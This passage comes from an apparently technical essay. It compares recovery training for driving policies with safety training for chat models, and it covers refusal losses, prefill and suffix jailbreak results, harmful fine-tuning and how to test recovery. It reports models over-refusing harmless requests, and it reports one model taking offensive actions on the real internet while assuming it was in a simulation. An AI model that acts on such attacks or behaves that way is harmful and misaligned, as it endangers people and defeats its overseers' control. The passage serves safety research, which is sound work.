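In *Lao Siji* (Chinese slang for an experienced driver), Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used much the same method as the *LaWanle* researchers to teach openpilot to turn at junctions. The original openpilot could keep its lane and follow the car ahead, and the team wanted to add turns without losing either skill. They used five types of training example.

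| Type | What the policy sees | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A recorded scene, with the route and the car's motion as new inputs | The path the driver took |
| Retention | A recorded scene with the new inputs switched off | The original openpilot's own path |
| Perturbed | A recorded scene from a shifted or rotated position | The path the driver took |
| Self-correction | A state the policy reached by its own driving | A path back, from a program with a map |
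| Target-free | A state the policy reached by its own driving | Any path with enough clearance |

For the target-free examples, the main penalty is max(0, 0.3 m − d), where d is the gap between the car's planned outline and a road edge or another road user. A car can always keep its distance by stopping, so Gao and colleagues let this penalty bend the planned path but not shorten it. Refusal is the chat model's equivalent of stopping, though this comparison is an inference. A loss that only penalises harmful text would be lowest for a model that refuses everything, so another part of the training has to penalise blanket refusal.

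Two parts of the training protect the original behaviour. The retention examples make up a quarter of the recorded human frames in each batch. An additional loss on every example keeps all outputs except the path, including the estimate of where the car ahead is, close to their original values.

On 433 simulated scenes scored from 0 to 1, the original openpilot averaged 0.377 and the trained policy averaged 0.907. Leaving the self-correction examples out of the final training lowered the average score by 0.117, and leaving out the perturbed examples lowered it by 0.063. Leaving out the retention examples lowered it by only 0.005, well below the 0.020 that the team treats as a reliable difference.

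Retention examples may still be useful. They are meant to keep the policy driving like the original when the new inputs are off, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure. The scenes test driving with those inputs on. The original skills did matter. When the team removed the rule that sets the speed from openpilot's estimate of the car ahead, along with two minor rules, front collisions that were the policy's fault rose from 15 scenes to 76.

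### Harmless requests as an anchor

The closest equivalent for a chat model is the anchor that Qi and colleagues used, which pairs harmless requests with the model's original answers. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) also uses the original model's answers but adds a short safety check before each one.

Lao Siji's retention examples switch the new inputs off, which clearly signals that the original behaviour applies. A chat model's task is harder in this respect because harmful and harmless requests arrive through the same input, so the examples themselves have to show where refusal should stop. Training the model on its original answers also preserves their faults. If it already refuses a harmless question about poisons, it will learn to keep refusing.

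Corrective data can be a small part of the mix. It made up a tenth of Codevilla and colleagues' driving data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful requests. Safety examples make up 1.6% of the dataset for one stage of Beam's training. The last two figures concern safety training in general, so they don't show how many recovery examples a model needs. The influence of examples also depends on more than their share of the data, since developers can weight them differently, as ChauffeurNet's developers did with perturbed driving.

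### Separate losses for refusing and unlearning

Masking does not change the model's ability to write the harmful text. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds a second loss that trains against that text.

They began with a weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies. Let S be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the refusal, and H the same factor for the harmful reply. DPO pushes the refusal up with a strength proportional to

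H^β / (S^β + H^β),

where β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, S and H are both 1 and the strength is 0.5. Suppose the harmful reply then becomes 100 times less likely while the refusal stays where it was. The strength falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. DPO has nearly stopped teaching the refusal, although the refusal is no more likely than before.

The new method, DOOR, avoids this by separating the two aims. For a request x, a refusal r and the opening h<k of a harmful reply, the loss is the average of

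−log π(r | x, h<k) + (2/β) × log(1 + H^β).

The first term is the recovery loss that Qi and colleagues used, with the harmful opening masked. It keeps training the model to refuse, however unlikely the harmful reply has become. The second term, for unlearning, falls from about 2.8 when H is 1 to about 0.4 when H is 0.01, with β at 0.5. It can't go below zero, so its effect on training fades once the harmful reply is rare. When the team instead lowered the probability of the harmful text without such a limit, the models' general ability dropped sharply.

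A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn a reply towards refusal. It multiplies each refusal token's loss by

(probability under a safer model / probability under the original model)^(1/5),

with a DPO-trained model as the safer one. If that model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 where the original gave it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2. A word that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1.

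The team trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B first, then Gemma-2-2B. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests come from XSTest.

| Training | Prefill success | Optimised suffix success | Harmless requests refused | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 40.9 / 42.2 | 57.7 / 53.6 |
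| Recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 39.6 / 40.0 | 56.4 / 51.3 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 45.6 / 43.8 | 56.4 / 47.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 40.7 / 40.7 | 56.5 / 50.4 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 44.0 / 44.0 | 57.3 / 50.7 |

Recovery examples alone account for most of the protection against prefills. Unlearning adds little there but helps more against suffixes, which the training didn't include. The token weights improve prefill protection slightly but raise refusals of harmless requests by 3.3 points on both models, or about 12 of 350. Llama keeps almost all of its HellaSwag accuracy under W-DOOR, while Gemma loses about three points.

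The over-refusal figures need some caution because they are high even for the untrained models and conflict with Coalson and Hong's test, in which recovery examples made Llama3-8B refuse far more harmless requests. The two teams used different training data and different harmless requests. Training length also matters, since W-DOOR's over-refusal and prefill success rate on Gemma both fell over ten passes through the data. A developer who stops early might therefore blame the method for over-refusal that more training would reduce.

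None of the methods in the table defended well against attacks that build up over several turns, which still succeeded 44.7% of the time against Llama with W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data lacked long conversations. Beam's examples, which include violations in earlier turns, are one way to add such conversations.

### Harmless half-written replies on alarming subjects

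Zhao and colleagues suspect that W-DOOR over-refuses because they cut the harmful replies at random points. Some of the resulting openings contained nothing harmful, so the model may have learned to refuse after innocent words. They didn't test this explanation, but choosing the cut with a safety classifier, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues did for their reset token, would remove many of the harmless openings.

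Alarming words also occur in good answers, so better cuts don't solve the whole problem. Suppose someone's dog has eaten rat poison and the reply so far is "This kind of poison stops the blood from clotting, so". The model should go on to explain that the dog needs a vet, who may give vitamin K. The same words could begin a reply to someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog, in which case the model should refuse. Training only on the second case would teach the model to refuse after those words whatever the request, so the mix needs both cases.

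Several teams already train on whole requests of this sort. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone made the model's replies much shorter. Adding harmless requests that the model might mistake for harmful ones reduced needless refusals and kept the model safe. *Self-ReSET* uses 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests and gives no reward for refusing a harmless one. For Beam, a judge model discards candidate answers that refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

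Training on whole requests teaches a model when to begin an answer, but not when to continue one that already sounds alarming. RECAP comes closer by using overcautious starts for harmless requests, but the model has to overcome those starts rather than continue them. The mix below adds answers that sound alarming but that the model should continue. The mix is an inference from these separate results, and each row rules out a shortcut that the other rows would allow.

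| Request | Reply so far | What the model should write | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nothing | A refusal | Waiting for harmful text before refusing |
| Harmful | Harmful opening by another writer | A refusal | Refusing only at the first word |
| Harmful | Harmful opening by the model itself | A refusal | Refusing only after someone else's text |
| Harmless but alarming | Nothing | A full answer | Refusing whenever the subject sounds dangerous |
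| Harmless but alarming | Harmless opening by another writer | The rest of the answer | Refusing after any join or alarming phrase |
| Ordinary | Nothing | The original model's answer | Giving up general skill for safety |

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Developers who add such examples therefore need to keep harmful requests in the same mix and, after every change, measure how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

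## Testing whether recovery works

A test without deviations can't show whether recovery training has worked, as ChauffeurNet's open-loop scores and Qi and colleagues' tests that started from an empty reply both show. The eight steps below are in the order a team would take them, and each draws on a lesson from driving. Applying those lessons to chat models is an inference, except where the evidence comes from language models.

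### Step 1: let the model act

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well steering error on recorded driving predicts actual driving. They trained 45 models in a simulator, varying the data, the network and the loss. At several points in training, they calculated each model's average squared steering error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips.

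The half of the models with the lowest steering error are the ones a team would be choosing between. Among these, steering error had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with completed trips in a town missing from the training data, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in completed trips.

Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single large mistake in a turn can end a trip but barely change an average over thousands of frames.

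Better error measures helped somewhat. One counts the frames where the model's steering angle is off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle. Its correlation with success was 0.64. With the fraction set at 10%, it identified the best-driving model in 10 of 12 comparisons, while squared error did so in 6.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in published results for newer systems. Across seven of them, distance from the human driver's path had no reliable relationship with closed-loop performance. NAVSIM's score, which is based on a planned path's collisions, road departures and progress, was much more closely related to it, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

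One system, SafeDrive, fell from third place in NAVSIM to fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, but their data fit this explanation poorly. The two systems that overtook SafeDrive made less progress in NAVSIM, and the version of the closed-loop score used in the comparison counts slow driving separately.

A shortcut for testing a chat model would be to measure the probability it assigns to a prepared refusal, without having it generate a reply. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop driving scores often penalise valid alternatives. The shortcut would likewise penalise a model that refuses in its own words, so the test should have the model write its whole reply.

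### Step 2: start from deviated states

The 2018 driving study also found that steering error predicted driving success much better when the test recordings included views away from the expert's path. The correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when the recordings included driving with disturbed steering. With two extra cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77.

NAVSIM's second version builds on this idea. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a test in two stages:

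1. The planner sees a real recorded frame and plans four seconds of driving. A simulation carries out the plan, which gives a first score and an end point.
2. The planner then sees several views from around the place where the human driver was after those four seconds. The team rendered these views in advance, at points half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart lengthwise. The planner makes a new plan from each view, and each plan gets a score.

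The final result is the first score multiplied by a weighted average of the second-stage scores. A view at distance d from the end of the planner's own first plan has the weight

exp(−d² / (2σ²)),

with σ² set to 0.1. If d is in metres, a view half a metre from the end point counts 29% as much as a view exactly there, and a view a metre away counts less than 1%. The planner's score therefore depends mostly on places its own plan would have taken it.

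The method needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation. Cao and colleagues compared the two on 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89. When they scored only the plans made from the original position, the correlation was 0.83. But those planners read exact positions instead of camera images, and the researchers checked the score against another simulator, so the result doesn't show how well the score predicts driving on a real road.

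The team also checked whether flaws in the rendered images were lowering the scores. LTF, one of the planners in the SimScale comparison, scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views. It scored 44.2 on rendered images from displaced positions. Rendering alone lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the drop probably came from the displacement.

A chat model needs a similar control, because it may be reacting to the change of writer rather than to the harm. The tester can start other replies with harmless text from the same writer and check whether the model breaks off there too.

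The weighting carries over less well because an attacker can choose states that the model would hardly ever reach by itself. Results for those states should be reported separately.

Popov and colleagues tested recovery more directly. In a simulator, they overrode the policy's steering for 300 milliseconds with a 30-degree turn to the left or right, then gave control back. On a route with two right turns, a cloned policy recovered from the first disturbance but hit the guard rail after the second, while the team's own policy completed the route. This is one illustrated example, not a measured rate, but it shows why one successful recovery isn't enough to test robustness. The equivalent test for a chat model is to insert harmful text, let the model continue, and insert more after it has recovered.

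### Step 3: separate forced and induced deviations

A tester can force a deviation by writing the harmful opening, or induce one by using an adversarial prompt or repeated sampling to get the model to write it. Forced deviations let the tester control the depth, position and wording, while induced ones show which states the model reaches under a realistic attack. Testers should report the two sets of results separately, because *LaWanle*'s policy learned to undo pushes without getting better at the turns it drove by itself.

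An induced attack succeeds only if the model starts a harmful reply and then fails to recover:

chance of harm = chance of a harmful start × chance of not recovering from it.

Suppose model A starts a harmful reply to 2 of 1,000 requests and recovers from neither, while model B starts 300 and recovers from 290. B's recovery rate is 97% and A's is zero, but the attack succeeds 1.0% of the time against B and 0.2% against A. An induced test should therefore report both how often the model starts a harmful reply and how often it recovers. In a forced test every reply starts out harmful, so the test measures only recovery.

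Outside testers can't always force a deviation, because Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefills. When a conversation sent to one of these models ends with the assistant's text, Agno's software now adds a user message. This prevents a failed request, but it also makes the model start a new turn instead of continuing the harmful reply. Refusal is much more likely in a new turn, as *Any-Depth Alignment* found with Claude Sonnet 4, so a tester who didn't notice the added message could overestimate how well the model resists prefills.

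According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic also no longer lets API customers of Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 go back and edit the messages, tools or instructions around the model's recorded reasoning during a conversation. On several slightly older models, the rule covers only new accounts. It is meant to stop others from training models on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic still supports some legitimate kinds of editing. The rule probably also makes it harder for outside testers to start these models partway through an altered task, though they can still put open-weight models in any state they like.

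A developer can run such tests on its own models. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a run where Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the run was not a simulation, then had the model act again. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is only one case, but it resembles the results with half-written replies, where models recognise harm and continue anyway.

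Anthropic has compared models in this way too. One test has models continue from recorded sessions of Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 under both of the test's prefill conditions. This ranks the two models but doesn't give a recovery rate. In a separate test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed 8.2%.

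### Step 4: hold out whole kinds of deviation

Test examples can be new to a model and still be very similar to its training data. The 2018 driving study tested its models in the town where they were trained and in a new town with different weather. In comparisons that varied one training choice at a time, the models completed 44% to 96% of their trips in the first town and 0% to 56% in the second. One model's completion rate fell from 84% in the familiar town to 4% in the new one. Nearly all the images were new in both tests, so holding out individual images would have missed the problem.

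For a chat model, a random split of harmful openers has the same weakness, because close variants of an opener can end up in both the training and test sets. A better split reserves for testing every opener of one style, all the harmful text written by one model, or a whole position or range of depths. The team has to choose what to reserve before training. If it changes the training in response to the test results, that kind of deviation is no longer a fair test, and the team needs to test on another kind.

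The split should also account for subject matter. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned copies of a coding model on different sets of 300 harmful examples. General harmful examples weakened the model's refusal of harmful programming requests more than two sets of harmful programming examples did, raising attack success to between 92% and 98% on three tests. Fine-tuning can therefore damage refusal on subjects far from that of the training data, and a test limited to the training subject may miss this damage.

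The team also needs a control model trained for just as long without recovery examples, as in *LaWanle*. Otherwise, the team may credit the examples with an improvement that comes from the extra training.

### Step 5: read the whole reply and keep the conversation going

A driving policy can start a turn correctly and still leave the road halfway through. Tian and colleagues found a similar failure in refusals. After fine-tuning the coding model on harmful programming examples, they gave it 110 harmful requests, grouped the requests by the probability the model assigned to opening with a refusal, and read the replies.

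| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Replies that turned harmful after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, 69% of the replies turned harmful. A test that checked only the first sentence would have counted these harmful replies as safe. This result comes from one model after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how often ordinary chat models fail this way.

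The team's defence, SafeHold, is for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. While the model trains on the customer's data, the company adds two losses, calculated on eight harmful requests of its own:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × first-token loss + 1.0 × refusal loss.

The first-token loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current and original predictions for the first token. The refusal loss covers every token of a fixed refusal. The table shows average attack success across five models and three tests, after fine-tuning on 300 general harmful examples.

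| Added losses | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token loss | 71.9% |
| First-token loss and only the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Refusal loss | 43.3% |
| First-token loss and refusal loss (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Training on the whole refusal clearly mattered. The models had an average attack success rate of 52.0% before any fine-tuning, so SafeHold left them safer than they started. But the comparison used one training run per setting, and the results were sensitive to the weight on the refusal loss. For one model, the average attack success rate with SafeHold was 35%, but it rose to 70% when the team halved that weight and to 59% when they doubled it. The advantage may therefore be smaller with other models or data.

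A model can also relapse several turns later. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) analysed 597 conversations in which master's students had tried to provoke misbehaviour in Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian data. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a safe reply after an unsafe one as a recovery, and called it absolute if the model stayed safe until the end of the conversation and temporary if it didn't.

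The classifier found unsafe replies in 202 conversations and recoveries in 87 of them. In conversations with a recovery, an unsafe stretch lasted 1.6 turns on average, and the model then stayed safe for 3.7 turns. With a larger version of the classifier, the averages were 2.1 and 2.3 turns, so the model looked worse at recovering even though its replies hadn't changed.

These figures don't show much about Minerva's ability to correct itself. A safe reply may follow an unsafe one just because the student then asked something harmless. Students also often ended the conversation once an attack had worked, before the model had a chance to recover or relapse. A stricter test would repeat the harmful request for a fixed number of turns, whatever the model did.

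### Step 6: measure recovery, delay, harm, relapse and over-refusal

Driving simulators record infractions as well as whether the car arrived. In the 2018 driving study, the average share of a route that a model covered had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions, so either measure alone would have given an incomplete picture. Tests of chat models also need several measures. The definitions below adapt those in the conversation study to cover half-written replies.

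| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate at a given depth | Replies that become safe and stay safe to the end, divided by all replies tested at that depth |
| Tokens before recovery | Tokens the model writes after taking over and before the harmful text stops |
| Harm already delivered | Usable harmful content from the model that the user can read before it recovers |
| Relapse rate | Replies that turn harmful again, divided by replies that became safe at least once |
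| Over-refusal | Harmless requests refused, divided by harmless requests tested |

Suppose a team tests 200 replies at a depth of 50 tokens. The model stops writing harmful text in 180 of them but later returns to it in 18 of those. The relapse rate is 18 out of 180, or 10%, and the recovery rate is 162 out of 200, or 81%. If the team ignored relapses, the recovery rate would be 90%.

Averaging the recovery delay over only the replies that recover can make a worse model look better. Suppose model A recovers in 95 of 100 replies, typically after 12 tokens, while model B recovers in 10 of 100, typically after 3. B would look faster. The team can avoid this by counting the delay in every unrecovered reply as longer than the test's limit and reporting the median over all replies. A's median would stay near 12 tokens, while B's would exceed the limit.

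A measure of the harm already delivered should count only text that the model wrote and the user could read. The opening therefore counts in an induced test, where the model wrote it, but not in a forced test, where the tester supplied it. In either test, text that a reset removes counts only if the user could read it before the reset.

Tests should measure over-refusal both at the start of a reply and midway through harmless replies on alarming subjects. Over-refusal can also rise while a model becomes less safe. In the SafeHold experiments, harmful fine-tuning without a defence raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 59%, while attack success rose from 52% to 95%. With SafeHold, over-refusal averaged 2.7%.

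The comparison of driving benchmarks also supports measuring usefulness. NAVSIM's progress measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, compared with 0.45 for its collision measure. But all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference between them to detect.

### Step 7: check what the judge counts

NAVSIM ignores a rule violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing into the other lane to pass an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real failures. Every automatic judge involves similar choices about what to count as a failure.

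The way to judge a chat model's responses that takes the least compute is keyword matching, which looks for common refusal phrases. *Any-Depth Alignment*, by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, applied it to only the next 50 tokens. The table compares the typical verdicts of a keyword check and a careful judge who reads the whole response.

| Reply to a harmful request | Keyword check | Careful judge |
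|---|---|---|
| Refuses in common words | Safe | Safe |
| Refuses in unusual words | Attack succeeded | Safe |
| Refuses, then gives harmful instructions | Safe | Attack succeeded |
| Repeats itself or changes the subject | Attack succeeded | Attack failed, reply unusable |
| Discusses the subject without usable detail | Attack succeeded | Attack failed, or mild harm |

The last two rows can change a result substantially. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten open models on harmful requests in their usual script or spelling and in rewritten forms. For one kind of rewriting, the models refused 25% of the requests on average. A keyword check would have given an attack success rate of about 75%, but 64% of the replies were off topic, 5% were unusable and only 5% were on topic.

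An on-topic reply may contain nothing useful to an attacker, because it can be a general discussion or a safety warning. Of the 12,000 replies, 548 were on topic, and a second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of them, about a fifth of the on-topic replies and 1% of the total. The main test cut each reply off at 96 tokens, which could have hidden harmful content later in the reply, but runs of 256 tokens gave similarly low rates. Bin Safi notes that reply length alone has changed attack success by up to 30 points in published comparisons, so testers should always report the length.

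Tian and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It first set aside empty, broken or unrelated replies, then scored the rest from 1 to 5 for harm. If a reply opened with a refusal and then turned harmful, the score depended on the harmful part. The judge scored each reply three times, and a median of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues counted only a 5, so a reply with a score of 4 would count as a successful attack only in Tian and colleagues' study.

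Tests should also count unusable replies separately, since a model may look safe simply because it can't do anything. Three of the defences the team compared with SafeHold left one model repeating itself so badly that it solved none of 164 programming problems. One version kept producing variations on "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that that that".

A judge's labels also need to be checked against people's. In the conversation study, the two versions of Llama Guard matched the organisers' labels 77% and 70% of the time. Most of these matches were conversations that Llama Guard and the organisers both labelled safe, so a classifier that labelled every conversation safe would have matched at least 65% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because the organisers judged whether a whole attack had worked, while Llama Guard judged each reply.

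*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the judge that sorted replies by topic, Bin Safi reports 0.76 to 0.88 on Arabic and English requests and their rewritten forms, but 0.59 to 0.70 on Hindi ones. A judge that works well on one kind of reply can be less reliable on another, so anyone testing recovery should check their judge on replies that change direction partway through.

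### Step 8: run enough trials

ChauffeurNet's final model recovered in all 20 runs of its recovery test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 trials without a failure, p is about 14%. It falls to 3% after about 100 and to 1% after about 300.

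Small tests also make comparisons unreliable. In the 2018 driving study, a model trained on 5 hours of driving completed 8% of its trips in the new town, and one trained on 25 hours completed 4%. With 25 trips each, that is two trips against one, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

A low failure rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

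1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes every request is equally vulnerable, but the average can also be 3% when some requests are more vulnerable than others. The table shows how often 100 attempts at the same request would succeed in three cases.

| How the 3% average arises | Requests that fail at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request fails 3% of the time | 95% |
| Half fail 6% of the time, the rest never | 50% |
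| 3% of requests always fail, the rest never | 3% |

A single reply to each request can't tell these cases apart, so the team has to sample each request many times. But repeated replies to one request are partly copies of the same trial. If a team samples each request m times, N replies are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between results for the same request. With 20 requests, 50 replies to each and r = 0.2, the 1,000 replies are worth about 93. More replies per request show how much an attacker gains by trying again, but only more requests show how widely the model fails. The team should therefore report both the average attack success rate and the share of requests that fail at least once within a stated number of attempts.
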